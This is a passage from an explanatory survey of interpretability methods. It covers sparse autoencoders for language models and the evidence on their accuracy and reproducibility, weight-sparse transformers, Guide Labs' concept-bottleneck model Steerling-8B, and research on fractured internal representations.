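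Explanations may also be harder to check here than in medicine. *Rollable Latent Space* notes that human operators are poor at interpreting radar images, and a traversal helps only if a person can recognise what has changed. Viewing angle is an exception, because a developer can compare its latents with the recorded direction.

### How far the public evidence goes

The evidence is stronger in finance than in defence. Several finance studies tested their models on data from later years, and Hadad, Tang and their colleagues measured how well the codes were separated. Kang and Kim's team came closest to measuring what the latents mean. They compared latents with market data and analysts' opinions, and both found that the match was often poor. In defence, the publicly available evidence on disentanglement described here comes from a small field of research based on one set of vehicles. The search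 for defence studies was brief and may have missed better ones.

None of the studies in either sector tested whether analysts, loan officers or military operators understood the latents. The stock-market profits come from simulated trading on past prices. No public report shows that any of the disentangled models has been deployed, though banks and armed forces may use such models without publishing the results.

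## Separating concepts inside large language models

FactorECG describes every patient with the same list of latents, which works because almost every heartbeat has a rate, a width and a height. But a recipe, a court ruling and a computer program have few properties in common, so a list that covered all text would need many thousands of entries, nearly all irrelevant to any one sentence. The entries would also depend on one another, since every text about pigs is also about mammals. Language is therefore a poor fit for a VAE with a few independent latents that each take a value for every input.

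Sparse autoencoders, which the first section mentioned as a way to separate overlapping concepts, assume instead that only a few of a language model's features are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). They work on the activations of a trained model, the numbers that one of its layers computes for each token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, if superposition is real, a layer may hold far more features than it has units. A sparse autoencoder therefore converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Researchers call these numbers latents, or features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) converted 2,304 activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at once depending on the setting.

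### Following one activation

The standard objective, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it, has two terms. Let x be the activations, x̂ the reconstruction and h the features. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a weight λ times the sum of the feature values, which cannot be negative. Many newer versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest features, a rule known as TopK.

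Suppose a layer has only two units, and the autoencoder has learned four features that point in opposite pairs: legal text (1, 0), cooking (−1, 0), French (0, 1) and questions (0, −1). For one token, the units hold (3, 0.2). *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) divides the processing of such an activation into three steps:

1. **Encoding.** The encoder compares the activation with each feature's direction. The readings are 3 for legal text, −3 for cooking, 0.2 for French and −0.2 for questions.
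2. **Selection.** A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. With k = 1, the TopK rule also removes French, and only legal text remains.
3. **Reconstruction.** The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its direction and adds the results. This gives (3, 0), with a squared error of 0.04.

The version with a penalty would drop French as well if λ were 0.5, since keeping it would reduce the error by 0.04 but add 0.1 to the penalty. It would also shrink legal text from 3 to 2.75, because the last 0.25 adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. TopK avoids this shrinkage because it limits the number of active features without penalizing their size.

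Researchers usually label each feature by having a language model read passages in which the feature is active and write a description. These descriptions can be wrong. In one study of Gemma-2-9B, a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Sparse features and independent latents

Sparse autoencoders share the goal of one concept per latent with the VAEs of earlier sections, but little else.

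| | Disentangling VAE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Data, such as images | Activations of a finished model |
| Number of latents | Usually far fewer than the inputs | Many more than the inputs |
| Training pressure | Independent latents | Few active latents |
| A typical latent | Has a value for every example | Is zero for most examples |
| Role in the prediction | The head uses the latents | The original model does not use them |

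The last row shows that a sparse autoencoder is a post-hoc explanation, so it can misrepresent the model in the same way a heatmap can.

Sparsity can help identify the true factors when independence is not enough. In the theory section, the rotated latents u and v were as independent as the true factors a and b. But if a and b are rarely active together, a sparsity penalty favors the original axes. When a is 1 and b is 0, for example, both u and v are about 0.71, so the rotated pair has two active latents instead of one and a penalty of 1.41 instead of 1. This stops working if two features always occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can then reliably separate them without further assumptions.

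Sparsity also distorts features when one concept implies another. Separate features for "pig" and "mammal" would both be active on a text about pigs. The autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead. Karvonen and colleagues describe how this effect, called absorption, might leave a feature for words that start with S active on 95% of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. Anyone who trusted the feature's label would draw the wrong conclusion about that 5%.

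*SAEBench* tests separation by changing features and checking for side effects. One test checks whether this can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. Karvonen and colleagues ran eight such measures on more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. The Matryoshka type, which learns broad and narrow features in a hierarchy, scored best on five of the eight at the usual levels of sparsity, although it reconstructed activations slightly less well than some others. For most other types, separation got worse as the number of features grew. The Matryoshka advantage did not fully carry over to Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that may represent the tested concepts too weakly to measure.

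### What the reconstruction costs

The accuracy cost of a sparse autoencoder is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. *SAEBench* reports it as the share of loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are because zeroing a layer can ruin a model's predictions. If the three losses were 2.3, 2.5 and 12.3, the score would be 98%, yet the probability the model gives the correct token would be about 18% lower on geometric average.

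Raw losses are easier to interpret. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions that used 320 active features each. The loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from 10.4% to 9.1%. This was the best result among the methods compared, but the set-up was favourable because each reconstruction started from the clean activations. Replacing the layers in sequence is harder, because earlier replacements alter the inputs to later layers. Even in the favourable set-up, a reader would have to consider up to 1,280 active features for every token.

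*ReSAE* also found that its method reproduced the model's behaviour better than ordinary autoencoders while explaining less of the variance in the activations. Variance explained, the most common measure of quality, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in many language models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

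### Sparse features against simple probes

If sparse features match real concepts, a small classifier that uses them should do well, especially with few labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. Their set-up resembles the pipeline for medical images, with a language model's activations in place of a photograph. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and boosted trees.

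The researchers imagined a developer who picks a method using separate validation data, because comparing the best results on the test data would favour whichever side had more attempts. Adding sparse features to the developer's options did not improve the final result. With plenty of data, the developer would have chosen sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. There was no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong, validation data could not be trusted, so the researchers compared the methods directly, and logistic regression on the raw activations did better.

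Sparse features also often transferred worse to unfamiliar text. One feature detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase at all. The natural name for this feature, "mentions of living rooms", would therefore be wrong.

An earlier report had found a small advantage for sparse features, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result can come mostly from a weak comparison. Sparse features from the last token alone beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also use the whole text.

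Sparse features did help the team notice problems in the data. A feature for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and three language models together classified about a quarter of the labels as wrong. Another feature, which seemed to detect AI-written text, was mostly active on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Logistic regression on the raw activations could also reveal both problems, although the single grammar feature was clearly more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

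*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a reply by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), who recommend in their title using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, but not to act on known ones. The two data problems fit this distinction. Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for, while a list of features can lead them to something nobody had thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that one probe finds a single coarse pattern where features can separate several. They present their study as one data point on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders, and classification is only one possible use.

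### Different features from each training run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a second training run would find the same features. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights, then used an algorithm to match each feature in one with a partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means identical directions.

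For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. For Pythia-160M, with about 33,000, 42% were. Across nine runs on Pythia, around 35% of features still appeared in only one. Many of these had clear descriptions, so a single run probably misses concepts that a person would recognise. Larger autoencoders had less overlap between runs, and the older type with a penalty on feature values had more overlap than TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

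The random seed caused similar trouble for VAEs in Locatello and colleagues' experiments. The problem is arguably worse for large language models, because a developer who wants to certify that a model has no feature for deception would need to know that the list of features is complete.

### Sanity checks and repairs

Korznikov and colleagues adapted the randomisation test for heatmaps to autoencoders. They fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained one. If the usual measures detect meaningful features, the partly random versions should score much worse.

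| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small, so a good score on these measures is weak evidence that trained features are meaningful. The results do not show that the features are meaningless, though, because one of the partly random versions let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves some room for learning. Delisle and Tan cite separate work by Chanin (2026), which found that several benchmark measures were noisy and failed to track whether an autoencoder had recovered the true features.

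Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so the concepts most likely to be missing are rare ones, which may be the ones that matter for a safety check.

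Delisle and Tan found a cause of part of the instability between runs and a way to fix it. In the worst-affected models, the features that mattered most to the model's predictions were the least reproducible, the opposite of what one would expect. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

Different runs of a TopK sparse autoencoder learn different features because a single direction holds most of the variance in the activations. Suppose the activation is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can reproduce it with a value of 10. Two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also reproduce it, with values of 6.25 each, because their vertical parts cancel. The TopK objective does not favour either solution as long as there are features to spare, so runs settle on different ones. Removing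 one of the pair can leave (5, −3.75), which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed feature look important. A penalty on the sum of the feature values favours the single feature, since 10 is less than 12.5. Adding such a penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2 raised the share of reproducible features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%.

Their preferred repair is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised reproducibility among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions by up to 44% less. The repair makes the most important features trustworthy enough to study, but only 44–68% of all features recurred between runs, so Paulo and Belrose's wider finding still holds.

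### Language models with mostly zero weights

Another response is to train a language model that is easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this for transformers, the standard architecture for language models, by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections and the model had fewer ways to spread a concept over many units.

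The models learned to continue Python code. To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them. The search fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average value, so the circuit had to do the task alone. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense ones.

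Python strings can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the closing mark needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes one number that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

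Researchers tested their understanding of a bracket-counting circuit more strictly. The circuit determines whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. With two open brackets in 10 tokens the average is 0.2, but in 100 tokens it is only 0.02, less than a single bracket would give in the short text. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Predicting a model's mistakes on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of its units, though the researchers who understood this circuit had spent about a day studying it.

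The other circuits were less tidy. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the whole network, compared with 41 for the components of the string circuit, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task. The team also chose the three circuits it studied by hand because they seemed simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

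In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. However, Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and current large models have billions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and the team considers them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The team has also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changing a readable unit in the sparse model produces a matching change in the dense one. This worked in two preliminary examples, though less strongly in one.

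### A language model with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs applies the concept bottleneck approach at a much larger scale. *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. According to the company, the model can trace any token it produces to the input text, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes the concept module as a bottleneck that every prediction must pass through, and argues that sparse autoencoders are used to search for controllable concepts in models that may not contain any.

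Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model learned thousands of concepts beyond those it was trained on. The additional concepts include British spelling and the word "you" across six languages.

Guide Labs claims performance "within range of" models trained on two to seven times as much data. This does not measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable, which would require comparison with an opaque model of the same size, trained with the same data and amount of computing. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes that interpretability reduces performance, because both improved as the company scaled its models over three orders of magnitude of computing. But interpretable models can improve with scale and still perform worse than opaque ones at every size.

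The bottleneck may also be incomplete. The software's documentation, also from Guide Labs, lists a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity" alongside the concepts. If that term feeds into the prediction, even a small correction could change the output. Suppose the concepts give one candidate word a score of 2.00 and another 1.95. A correction of 0.1 in favour of the second word would make the model choose it, and the named concepts would not explain that choice.

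A commenter in a forum discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised a related worry. As they understood the design, training rewards the model for matching its internal numbers to labelled concepts, which could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Leakage in ordinary concept bottleneck models shows that this is possible, but the comment is based on a blog post rather than a test of the model. A general web search in late 2026 found no independent test of Steerling-8B, though one may exist. Outsiders could run some checks on the released model, such as removing the correction term or changing a concept and measuring what else changes. Repeating the training is harder because the release does not include the training code.

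### Good performance from a disorderly network

Guide Labs expects representations to become more orderly with scale. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) warn that better performance does not necessarily make representations more orderly. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are fractured, meaning that several separate mechanisms implement one concept, and entangled, meaning that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

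Fracture in a network may not be visible in its output. Suppose one network draws a symmetric picture whose brightness at position x is 3|x|. A second network draws the same picture by computing the right half as 3·max(x, 0) and the left half as 3·max(−x, 0), then adding them. If one weight changes from 3 to 4, the first picture stays symmetric, but the second becomes brighter on one side only.

Kumar and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. Visitors to the website Picbreeder chose between images drawn by small networks, and the networks behind the chosen images produced the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The team then trained a network with the same structure, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull in the usual way, and it did so almost perfectly.

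The two networks were very different inside. The evolved one had symmetric patterns from its early layers, and changing certain single weights opened the mouth or closed an eye. The trained one showed no symmetry until its final layer, and changing its weights distorted the image in meaningless ways. Choosing other axes did not reveal a hidden order, so the problem seems to be more than the rotated latents described in the theory section. Two further images gave similar results. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the point in causal terms: two representations can match on everything observed and still differ under intervention.

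These experiments show that networks with identical behaviour can have very different representations, but they give much less evidence about how often this happens. Each network draws a single image, and the trained network might have had to learn symmetry if it had been given many examples of skulls. People also guided the evolution by eye, which probably favoured networks whose variations made sense to them.

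The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. These are a handful of trials on old models, and the two GPT-4o tasks differ in more than the mechanism, since replacing words can break the grammar. Studies of networks' internals, which Kumar and colleagues also cite, give more direct evidence. A model trained on the board game Othello tracked the board with many rules for particular squares instead of the general rules of the game.

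GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues point out that the model could have learned either a single procedure for addition or enough separate ones to cover the usual cases, and correct answers alone do not show which.
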